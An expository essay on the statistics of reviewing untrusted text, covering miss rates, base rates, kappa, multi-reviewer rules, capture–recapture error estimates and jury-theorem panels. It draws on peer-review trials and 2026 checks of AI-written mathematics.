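# How many reviewers it takes to trust a text, and whether an LLM judge can replace them

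## What a review of untrusted text has to establish

Text is untrusted when nobody can rely on its author to be correct, honest or harmless. The author may be a student, an anonymous contributor, a paid contractor or, increasingly, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Someone has to check such a text before anyone uses it, but expert readers are scarce and even good ones miss mistakes. So people who depend on untrusted text, such as journal editors, software teams or a government office with a chatbot, have to decide how many reviewers a text needs and whether a machine can replace some of them.

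A machine reviewer is usually an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to read a text and return a verdict or a score. It can look for anything a human reviewer might, from an arithmetic slip to an insulting tone, and it too is sometimes wrong.

AI models wrote a great deal of mathematics in 2026, and people came to accept the results in quite different ways.

### How people accepted AI-written mathematics in 2026

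In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than *n*. The model constructed arrangements with far more pairs. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and understood it well enough to improve it. Their paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), gives a simpler and somewhat more general version. The model's construction needed many suitable primes, and one of the nine, Will Sawin, saw after reading it that a single prime was enough.

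The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, carries a million-dollar prize. In September OpenAI published a proof that a smooth fluid at rest, under a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. A team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the two versions and found that they did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but in a different way from the paper, and that OpenAI acknowledges its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The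 computer had therefore checked a different argument from the one human readers were struggling through.

People and a computer shared the work of checking a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved that the theory exists, in the sense of being mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists reviewed the proof and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had not read it the way the nine mathematicians read theirs. The Lean code runs to about a million lines and the written proof to 1,147 pages, which the members "do not claim to fully understand", as quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee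 checked whether the definitions and the problem statement in the code agree with standard usage. The check was worth doing, because the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the thing constructed is Yang–Mills theory, as Douglas and colleagues report in a later statement. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

The counts of nine and five reviewers are hardly comparable, because the nine vouched for an argument and the five vouched for the wording of a theorem whose proof a computer had already checked.

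On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and a day later it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit caught the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts did. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, so somebody has to read the rest, which is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard went through thirty manuscripts in his field and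 found seven that seemed relevant and one with a Lean check. OpenAI later described such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

### Faults, judgements and things a program can check

The sign error is a *definite fault*, meaning that it is either present or not, and competent readers agree about it once someone points it out. One reader is enough to establish such a fault, but any given reader may miss it. Extra reviewers help only by making it more likely that someone notices it.

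On other questions, competent people still disagree after they have all looked carefully. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is a weak kind of existence proof. He says the official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, expressly excludes this kind unless other techniques establish further properties of the result. He doesn't claim to have found a wrong step. Jaffe sits on the committee that accepted the proof, so the dispute probably didn't arise because someone overlooked the clause. The two sides disagree about whether the theorem deserves the name OpenAI gave it, which is a *matter of judgement*. More reviewers can only show how opinion divides on such a question, because there is no overlooked answer for them to find.

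Some faults look like matters of judgement only because nobody has written down the standard. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules in it are right, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. Tallam's remedy is for someone in authority to decide what the answer was supposed to help the citizen do, after which the missing deadline counts as a fault.

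A program can check some claims without a reviewer, such as whether a Lean proof is valid, whether a quoted sentence appears in its stated source, or whether a cited paper exists. It makes sense to remove these from the review first, since a reviewer (or an LLM judge) adds uncertainty to a question that has an exact answer.

When Lean accepts a file, the *formal* statement in it has been proved, but that statement may not mean the same as the conjecture in ordinary words. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of a model's attempts at 100 conjectures, makes this distinction. For example, a theorem about every odd number divisible by four will pass the checker whatever it asserts, because there are no such numbers. To find such mismatches, the study had one model translate the Lean statements back into literal English, with instructions to preserve any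 drift in meaning rather than correct it. A separate LLM judge then compared the translation with the original conjecture and listed the discrepancies. The exact check therefore still left a judgement to make, but about a much shorter text, the statement, and the Yang–Mills committee was in the same position.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Suppose a reviewer looks for definite faults and either accepts or rejects each text. Two numbers describe how good the reviewer is. The *miss rate* is the share of bad texts the reviewer accepts. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good texts the reviewer rejects. A third number, the *base rate*, is the share of texts that are bad before any review, so it doesn't depend on the reviewer.

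Suppose 1,000 texts arrive and 20 of them are bad, a base rate of 2%. The reviewer has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

- Of the 20 bad texts, the reviewer rejects 16 and accepts 4.
- Of the 980 good texts, the reviewer rejects 49 and accepts 931.

That leaves 935 accepted texts, of which 4 are bad, or 0.4%. Review has cut the share of bad texts to about a fifth of what it was. But the reviewer has also rejected 65 texts, of which only 16 were bad. The reviewer wrongly rejects just one good text in twenty, but good texts are so much more common than bad ones that three in four rejections are mistakes.

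In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*:

- share of accepted texts that are bad = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))
- share of rejected texts that are bad = *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In a worse pile, where 200 of the 1,000 texts are bad, the same reviewer accepts 800 texts, of which 40 (5%) are bad, and rejects 200, of which 160 (80%) are bad. An acceptance is now less trustworthy and a rejection far more trustworthy, even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

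Real base rates can be lower than either figure. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, and Retraction Watch gives their result: about one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, against one in 2,828 in 2023. At one in 277, the reviewer above would be right in only about one rejection out of eighteen. (Whether a reference exists sounds like a pure lookup, but the audit still used AI to tell invented references from real ones with informally shortened titles.)

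The base rate for OpenAI's manuscripts depends on what "bad" means. Counting only the three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts gives 0.4%. Including the 14 revised manuscripts gives 2.4%, though some of those revisions only made hypotheses clearer, and one corrected an outdated citation. Both figures cover only what had been found within a day. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that an LLM-based verifier found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. That result can't serve as a base rate for the whole release, because each of the 11 claimed to solve a central problem in its area. A nontrivial mistake also doesn't necessarily mean that a theorem is false, since authors can often repair the proof. Anyone counting bad texts must first decide whether a repairable mistake makes a text bad.

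Measuring a miss rate requires a set of texts that somebody has already judged good or bad. These judgments, called *reference labels*, count as correct for the test, but they can also be wrong. If someone had tested a reviewer on 6 October using OpenAI's decision to publish as the reference label, correctly spotting the sign error would have counted as a false alarm.

### Why 98% agreement can mean nothing

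People often report a simpler number, the share of texts on which two reviewers agree, or on which a reviewer agrees with the reference labels. This number is close to useless when bad texts are rare. In the pile with 20 bad texts, a reviewer who accepts everything unread agrees with the reference labels 98% of the time. The reviewer from the worked example scores lower, at 94.7%, despite catching 16 of the 20.

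*Kappa*, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Chance-level agreement is how often the reviewer's verdicts would match the labels if both were assigned at random, with their overall acceptance rates unchanged. The reviewer in the example accepts 93.5% of texts, and 98% are labelled good. By chance, 0.935 × 0.98 = 91.63% of texts would be both accepted and labelled good, and 0.065 × 0.02 = 0.13% would be both rejected and labelled bad, so the verdicts would match the labels on about 91.8% of texts.

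| Reviewer, against the reference labels | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything, 20 of 1,000 bad | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0 |
| Worked example, 20 of 1,000 bad | 94.7% | 91.8% | 0.36 |
| Same reviewer, 200 of 1,000 bad | 92.0% | 68.0% | 0.75 |

Kappa ranks the two reviewers correctly. In the last row, however, the same reviewer's kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.75, with the same error rates, only because the collection contains more bad texts. We therefore can't infer much from one collection's kappa about another collection with a different base rate. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are more likely to hold across collections, at least while the faults stay equally hard to spot.

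Reviewers can agree, however one measures agreement, and still be wrong. Tallam points out that five people who share a misunderstanding will agree with one another. Tallam also cites an analysis of 284 papers on long machine-written texts, which found that more than half of the papers did not report whether their human reviewers agreed.

### What "enough" means

"Enough reviewers" can mean the smallest number that brings the expected harm from missed texts below a stated limit, with an acceptable number of false alarms. If *N* texts arrive, *b* is the share that the review should catch, *m* is the miss rate of the whole review (however many people take part) and each missed text does harm *h*, the expected harm is *N* × *b* × *m* × *h*.

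Suppose each bad text that slips through costs $500 to fix, and the organisation will tolerate $1,000 of such damage per 1,000 texts. One reviewer with a 20% miss rate leaves 4 bad texts, or $2,000 of expected damage, so the review as a whole has to get its miss rate down to 10%. If a missed text costs only $100, the same reviewer leaves $400 of damage and is enough alone. The reviewer also wrongly rejects 49 good texts, which somebody has to rescue or rewrite. A second reviewer may raise or lower that number, depending on how the two verdicts are combined. An organisation can't work out how many reviewers are enough until it states how much harm it will tolerate.

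The limit also depends on whether someone wants to trust one text or a whole collection. A reader who picks a single accepted text from the example faces a 0.4% chance that it is bad, which is fine for many purposes. But someone who owns all 935 accepted texts can be nearly sure that the collection contains something bad, without knowing where. If each of the 20 bad texts independently has a 20% chance of getting through, the chance that none does is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, holds roughly this view of OpenAI's release. According to Infobae, he expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. This is a reasonable opinion about the collection, but it doesn't help a mathematician who wants to build on one particular manuscript.

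Errors do even more damage in a collection whose texts depend on one another. The sign error, for example, brought down two further manuscripts. If a result rests on fifty accepted texts, each with an independent 0.4% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is nearly one in five.

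## Finding definite faults with one, two or more human reviewers

Expert readers miss most of the errors in a bad manuscript. Some journal editors have tested this by planting errors in a paper and counting how many their reviewers report.

### What one reader misses

In an experiment published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish, wrote eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Richard Smith reports in *Peer review*, a 1997 editorial in the same journal, that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. Godlee's team was testing whether reviewers do better when they can't see the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports, but neither change made a significant difference.

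A larger trial at the BMJ tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 reviewers agreed to read the papers, one at a time over most of a year. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reported that they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70% each time. The major error they caught most often was biased randomisation, in which something other than chance influenced who got which treatment.

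Between the first and second papers, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop and another received a self-teaching package. On the second paper, these groups found 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, compared with 2.13 for reviewers without training. Six months later, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers* surveys ten trials, only one of which counted detected errors. That trial's figures (3.25 of nine with training, 2.7 without) look like those for the third paper of the trial described here. The evidence that training helps reviewers catch errors therefore seems to come from a single experiment, which found a small effect.

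A reviewer can miss most of the errors in a paper and still correctly reject it. These papers were bad enough to deserve rejection, and 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial recommended rejecting the first one, as did 58% of those who later dropped out. The miss rate for the paper as a whole was therefore between 30% and 42%, well below the 70% for any one error, because a reviewer needs to find only one of the nine serious errors to reject the paper. When a manuscript's only error is a wrong sign, the reviewer has just one chance to find a fault.

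Training had a clearer effect on these verdicts than on the error counts. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the reviewers without training, and the gap was similar on the third. But we can't tell whether the trained reviewers judged better or just became harsher, because the trial included no good papers.

The counts may also understate what the reviewers saw. Trisha Greenhalgh of the University of Oxford, who unknowingly took part in the eight-error experiment, recalls telling the BMJ that the paper had fatal flaws, listing three of them and offering to look for more. The journal never asked. Such a reviewer scores three out of eight for a correct and decisive verdict. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped early too. I doubt

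 that early stopping explains most of the misses, though. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, against more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the paper.

People who check the output of AI systems also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as outright errors.

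### Readers miss more when faults are rare

Most real collections contain fewer errors than the BMJ's test papers, and people miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance.

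People miss rare targets partly because they expect few and so answer "no" more readily, which also reduces their false alarms, and partly because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, a second reader should help a good deal, since two people's minds are unlikely to wander at the same moments. A second reader helps less if both have learned to expect nothing and accept the same doubtful cases.

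Most of this evidence comes from images, and there is less of it for text. The closest study is *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments*, which reports that people's intuitions about whether content is true adapt to the share of true content they have been seeing, and that they carry these intuitions into new settings. A reviewer who has just read two hundred sound chatbot answers may well be inclined to trust the next one.

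A miss rate measured on a test set with many faults is therefore probably too low for a collection with few. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of bad texts when half the texts are bad, but 40% when only 20 in 1,000 are. Eight of those 20 bad texts then get through, instead of the four expected from the test.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Detection rose only with bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right, but false alarms rose too.

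Epping and colleagues tried something similar on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labeled, but either 20% or 50% of the practice images on which workers got feedback. Workers who practiced on the 50% set missed fewer cancerous cells. An editor could copy this by slipping texts with known faults into the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. But this may be no better than hiring a second reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over double screening.

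### Rejecting a text if anyone objects

One reader is enough to establish a definite fault, so the natural rule for several reviewers is to reject a text if any of them objects. Suppose each of *n* reviewers has miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake on a text makes another's no more or less likely.

- A bad text gets through only if all *n* reviewers miss it, which has probability *m*ⁿ.
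- A good text gets through only if none of them raises a false alarm, which has probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The reviewers therefore reject it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Reducing the miss rate to a target *t* takes at least log *t* / log *m* reviewers, rounded up. With a miss rate of *m* = 0.3 per reviewer, about the rate at which the more persistent BMJ reviewers failed to reject the first paper, and a target of 1%, the formula gives 3.8, so four reviewers are needed. The table adds a false-alarm rate of 5% and applies both rates to 1,000 texts, of which 20 are bad.

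| Reviewers | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Bad texts accepted, of 20 | Good texts rejected, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 49 |
| 2 | 9% | 9.8% | 1.8 | 96 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.3% | 0.5 | 140 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 18.5% | 0.2 | 182 |

Four reviewers meet the target, but they reject 18.5% of the good texts. The second reviewer catches about four more bad texts and rejects 47 more good ones, or 11 for each extra catch. The fourth catches 0.4 more bad texts on average and rejects another 42 good ones, or more than 100 for each extra catch.

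Whether adding reviewers is worthwhile depends on what happens after an objection. A reviewer who finds a definite fault can point to the line, and an editor can check it without rereading the whole text. If an objection only leads to such a check, a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve, but if it leads to the text being discarded, four reviewers may do more harm than two.

The numbers are worse for a single error in a long manuscript. The BMJ reviewers missed 71% of the major errors in their first paper. At that rate, two reviewers would both miss a particular major error half the time, and three would all miss it 36% of the time. It would take fourteen reviewers to reduce that to 1%. At the rates in *EduPanel*, a 56% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate, it would take eight experts, but 57% of the correct assessments would then draw an objection from at least one of them.

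Under this rule, an extra reviewer can't raise the miss rate, however careless that reviewer is. A majority vote doesn't guarantee this. When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students, it missed more of the rare cancerous cells than the average student did.

### How pairs of readers do in practice

Medical researchers have a good deal of data on this rule because they use it to find studies for *systematic reviews*, which gather all the research on a question, such as whether a drug works. A database search returns thousands of records, and people screen the titles and abstracts to decide which studies to read in full.

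In abstract screening, a relevant study corresponds to a fault. A reader who discards its abstract misses the study, and a reader who keeps an irrelevant abstract raises a false alarm. If two people screen every abstract and one vote is enough to keep it, they apply the same rule as reviewers who reject a text if any of them objects.

*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 280 people on an online platform each received 100 abstracts, drawn at random from the material of two published reviews. They made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, so about twelve people judged each one. If two reviewers miss studies independently, both should miss 13% of 13%, or 1.7% (1.8% using the unrounded miss rate).

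| | One reader | Two readers, if independent | Two readers, measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies missed | 13.4% | 1.8% | 2.5% (1.2–4.9%) |
| Irrelevant abstracts kept | 20.8% | 37.3% | 31.3% (29.0–33.6%) |

The pairs missed somewhat more than the rule predicts, although the prediction lies within the margin of error, and they raised clearly fewer false alarms than predicted. Both differences would be expected if some abstracts mislead most readers, because two people would then tend to make mistakes on the same ones. The rule is still a decent approximation for this task, since the second reader removed about 81% of the misses, compared with the 87% expected if readers made mistakes independently.

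An older study seems to fit the formula even better. In *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* (2002), Edwards and colleagues had four reviewers screen 22,571 records, with two to each record. Single reviewers missed 8% of the eligible trials on average, while pairs missed between 0 and 1%. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, pairs would be expected to miss 0.6%.

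This agreement is partly circular. The researchers obtained full reports only for records that at least one reviewer had picked, so a trial that both reviewers discarded could never appear on the list of trials they should have found. The researchers estimated the number of such trials from the overlap between reviewers, a method that normally assumes the reviewers are independent.

Of the records that both readers picked, 81% were eligible, compared with 22% of those that only one reader picked. Requiring both readers to agree would therefore have excluded mostly ineligible records, but also every eligible trial that only one reader had picked.

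Since one reader's vote is enough to select a record or fault a text, the second reader needs to read only the records that the first discarded or, when the task is to find faults, the texts that the first accepted. Stoll, Izadi and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of a Second Reviewer for Study Selection in Systematic Reviews*, note that a US health research agency suggests this as one way to save work. They also mention an earlier study in which keeping every record that either reader picked was as effective as discussing the disagreements, and cheaper. When few texts are bad, however, the saving is small, because the first reader accepts nearly everything. Faults are also rarer in the texts left for the second reader, because the first has already caught some.

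### Why some single readers miss nothing and others miss half

Individual reviewers vary widely around these averages. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, collected 23 screenings by nine individual reviewers, including those in the Edwards study. The median reviewer missed 5% of the relevant studies, with a range of 0 to 58%. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three less experienced ones.

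One person accounts for much of the spread. This reader missed 11 of 19 studies in one review, 7 of 36 in another and 3 of 18 in a third, which makes 21 of the 53 misses across all 23 screenings. A more experienced colleague who screened the same three sets missed 2, 2 and 0. "Less experienced" is relative here, as the reader had a master's degree in public health and more than two years of screening practice, and both people had done a trial run on 50 records. Nobody has a full explanation for the 11 misses. (With only 19 studies to find, each miss also adds five percentage points.)

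Vague questions probably made the readers perform worse. Both did best on the review with the narrowest question, which covered one population, one intervention and one pathogen. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suggest that a broader question leaves more to each reader's interpretation. Some apparent carelessness may therefore be disagreement about what counts as relevant, as with the chatbot's missing deadline.

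Experience doesn't guarantee a low miss rate either. Stoll and colleagues did the screening in their own study, and both screeners were highly experienced and had helped write the selection criteria. They screened 15,000 records for a review with a broad question that eventually included 242 reports. At the abstract stage, one screener wrongly discarded 9.1% of those reports and the other 6.6%. They did no better at the full-text stage, where they wrongly discarded 11.9% and 6.6%.

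Missed studies don't always change a review's conclusions. For seven of the 23 screenings, researchers repeated the meta-analysis, which pools the results of individual studies, without the studies the reader had missed. The findings changed substantially in three cases, all screened by the reader with the 21 misses. In the other four, screened by experienced readers, the findings changed negligibly or not at all.

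The number of missed studies doesn't by itself determine how much a review's findings change. Missing 3 of 18 studies changed one review's findings substantially, while missing 2 of 19 made a negligible difference to another's.

Waffenschmidt and colleagues conclude that one experienced reader is acceptable for a *rapid review*, which trades some completeness for speed. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* estimates that using a single reader saves about 60% of the screening time. But the reassuring evidence about conclusions comes from only two experienced people, so an organisation that wants to rely on a single reader would do better to measure that reader's accuracy than to infer it from a job title.

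### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Comparing two readers' findings can also help estimate how many errors both missed. The mathematician George Polya gave a short argument for this in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). Suppose one proofreader finds 30 errors and another finds 24, including 20 that the first also found. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34 different errors.

The second proofreader found 24 errors, including 20 of the 30 that the first had found, which suggests a detection rate of two thirds. If 24 is two thirds of the total, the text contains 36 errors. Together, the proofreaders found 34, so two would remain.

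In general, let *M* be the unknown number of errors, and let the two readers detect each error independently with probabilities *p* and *q*. The first reader then finds about *A* = *Mp* errors, the second about *B* = *Mq*, and both find about *C* = *Mpq*. Multiplying *A* by *B* and dividing by *C* removes the unknown probabilities:

- total errors *M* ≈ *AB* / *C*
- errors that neither reader found ≈ (*A* − *C*)(*B* − *C*) / *C*

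In the example the second formula gives 10 × 4 / 20 = 2.

The idea is older than Polya's note. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces it to the physicist Ernest Rutherford's counts of flashes of light, and says that demographers use it to estimate births and deaths. When the readers find no errors in common, Polya's formula would divide by zero, so *Proofreading Example* also gives a variant with *C* + 1 in the denominator. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) gives a rigorous theorem to support the argument.

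The method can be applied to the abstracts that Stoll and colleagues screened. One reader discarded 22 of the 242 eligible reports and the other discarded 16, so both kept 204. The formula gives 22 × 16 / 204, or about 1.7 eligible reports that both discarded. Stoll and colleagues could not count these directly, and they acknowledge that their figures may therefore understate the misses.

Polya calls independence an essential assumption, and it usually fails in a way that makes the formula underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose a text has 20 easy errors, which each reader catches with probability 0.9, and 20 hard ones, which each catches with probability 0.2. On average each reader finds 18 easy errors and 4 hard ones, and they have 17 in common (16.2 easy and 0.8 hard). The formula then gives 22 × 22 / 17, or about 28 errors in all, which would leave only one or two unseen, when 13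 actually remain. A high overlap lowers the estimate, and here the overlap is high because both readers found most of the easy errors.

The estimate is also too low if the readers confer, or if one can see the other's marks. It can be too high if they look for different things. A copy editor and a statistician may find hardly any of the same errors, even when together they have found nearly all of them.

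The *m*ⁿ rule also underestimates how many errors remain when some are harder to spot than others. In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) notes that "adn" is much easier to spot than a misspelling in the German title of a probability journal, and that a wrong cross-reference to an equation is harder still. In one plausible case Tierney calculated, where readers catch 90% of errors on average, the number of remaining errors is 2.1 times what the rule predicts after two readings and 22 times after four. The gap grows because the errors left for later readers are mostly the ones that are hard to see.

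More reviewers are needed when some bad texts are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the bad texts have a miss rate of 10% and the other half 50%, so the average is still 30%. Four independent reviewers now miss 3.1% of the bad texts instead of 0.8%, and it takes six to reach the 1% target.

Tierney suggests sorting errors into categories of similar difficulty and keeping a separate tally for each. Polya's formula then works again in the example with 40 errors, giving 18 × 18 / 16.2 = 20 easy errors and 4 × 4 / 0.8 = 20 hard ones. But the 0.8 is an average. Two real readers will usually share one hard error or none, so the estimate for a single text will be unreliable or undefined. To estimate how many hard errors remain, an editor has to add up the tallies from many texts before applying the formula.

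## How many human opinions settle a matter of judgement

Competent readers who have overlooked nothing can still disagree about whether a text is good, fair or truthful. Rejecting a text if anyone objects suits definite faults but works badly for these judgements. If 30% of qualified readers would dislike an essay, at least one of nine reviewers will object to it 96% of the time. So people who review disputed texts usually vote or average their scores, and they need to know how many opinions make the result trustworthy.

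### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic answer in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and that voters judge independently, each with the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half. *Condorcet's jury theorem* states that the probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the number of voters increases through the odd numbers.

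If *n* voters are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* that makes a majority. Here *k* is the number of correct votes, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. With three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

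| Each reviewer is right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

When reviewers are right less than half the time, each added reviewer makes the majority verdict less likely to be correct, so the best panel is a single person.

Few qualified readers are wrong more often than not in general, but some texts mislead most of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a trial with witnesses who seem honest and are lying. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time on four texts out of five, but only 40% of the time on the fifth. They are still right 80% of the time on average. Yet a majority of three is right only 84.8% of the time, five reach 85.7%, and nine slip back to 85.3%.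 A huge panel would be right 80% of the time, no better than one reviewer, because it would get every ordinary text right and every misleading one wrong. (Mistakes that cluster on the same texts are no longer independent, so the theorem doesn't apply.)

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists whatever the panel decides. A news story usually is or isn't accurate, but there may be no fact about whether an essay is good beyond what qualified readers tend to think of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in politics the question itself is often ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election, for example, may be judging who would serve the public good or who would satisfy the citizens' preferences. Reviewers asked whether a chatbot's answer is "good" face the same ambiguity if one judges its accuracy and another its usefulness. Asking about accuracy and usefulness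 separately would probably help more than adding another reviewer.

When no correct answer exists, the table is still useful if *p* is the share of all qualified readers who would accept a particular text. The table then gives the chance that a panel reaches the same verdict as most of those readers would. If 80% of them would accept the text, a panel of five accepts it 94.2% of the time. If only 60% would, even a panel of nine rejects it more than one time in four, and it takes about a hundred reviewers to bring that down to 2%. A larger panel's verdict is more stable, meaning that another panel would probably repeat it. But if most qualified readers share a prejudice, a larger panel will also reproduce that prejudice more reliably.

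### Averaged scores

When reviewers give scores instead of verdicts, the calculation is different. The *reliability* of a panel's average score is its expected correlation with the average score of a second panel of the same size, drawn from the same pool and scoring the same texts. A reliability of 1 means the two panels' average scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For a single reviewer, reliability is the correlation between two reviewers' scores.

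The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 for how reliability grows. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has

- reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A share *r* of the variation in single scores comes from differences between texts that reviewers agree on, and the remaining 1 − *r* comes from individual reviewers' tastes, moods and slips. Averaging *k* scores leaves the common part unchanged and divides the individual part by *k*. The common part's share of the variation in the averaged scores is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which is the same formula.

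If a single reviewer has reliability *r*, a panel needs *k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*)) reviewers, rounded up, to reach a target reliability *R*. With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.3 and a target of 0.8, *k* is 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.2) = 9.3, so the panel needs ten reviewers. A target of 0.9 would require 21.

A single-reviewer reliability of 0.3 is realistic. *PainterBench* (2026) gives 0.39 for the creativity of drawings from a collection of 11,075. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored people speaking a second language, and the single-rater reliability for fluency was 0.37. The same theory predicts that one rater's scores should correlate at about 0.60 with the average of all 80, and the measured correlations ran from 0.57 to 0.62 across ten criteria.

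Other tasks need more or fewer people. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends 10 to 20 raters for most ratings of words, because two participants' scores usually correlate at 0.2 or more. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) analyses a writing assessment in which two human raters, each scoring two tasks, reached a reliability of 0.81. Some of that reliability came from the second task, and the second rater added more than any later one would have.

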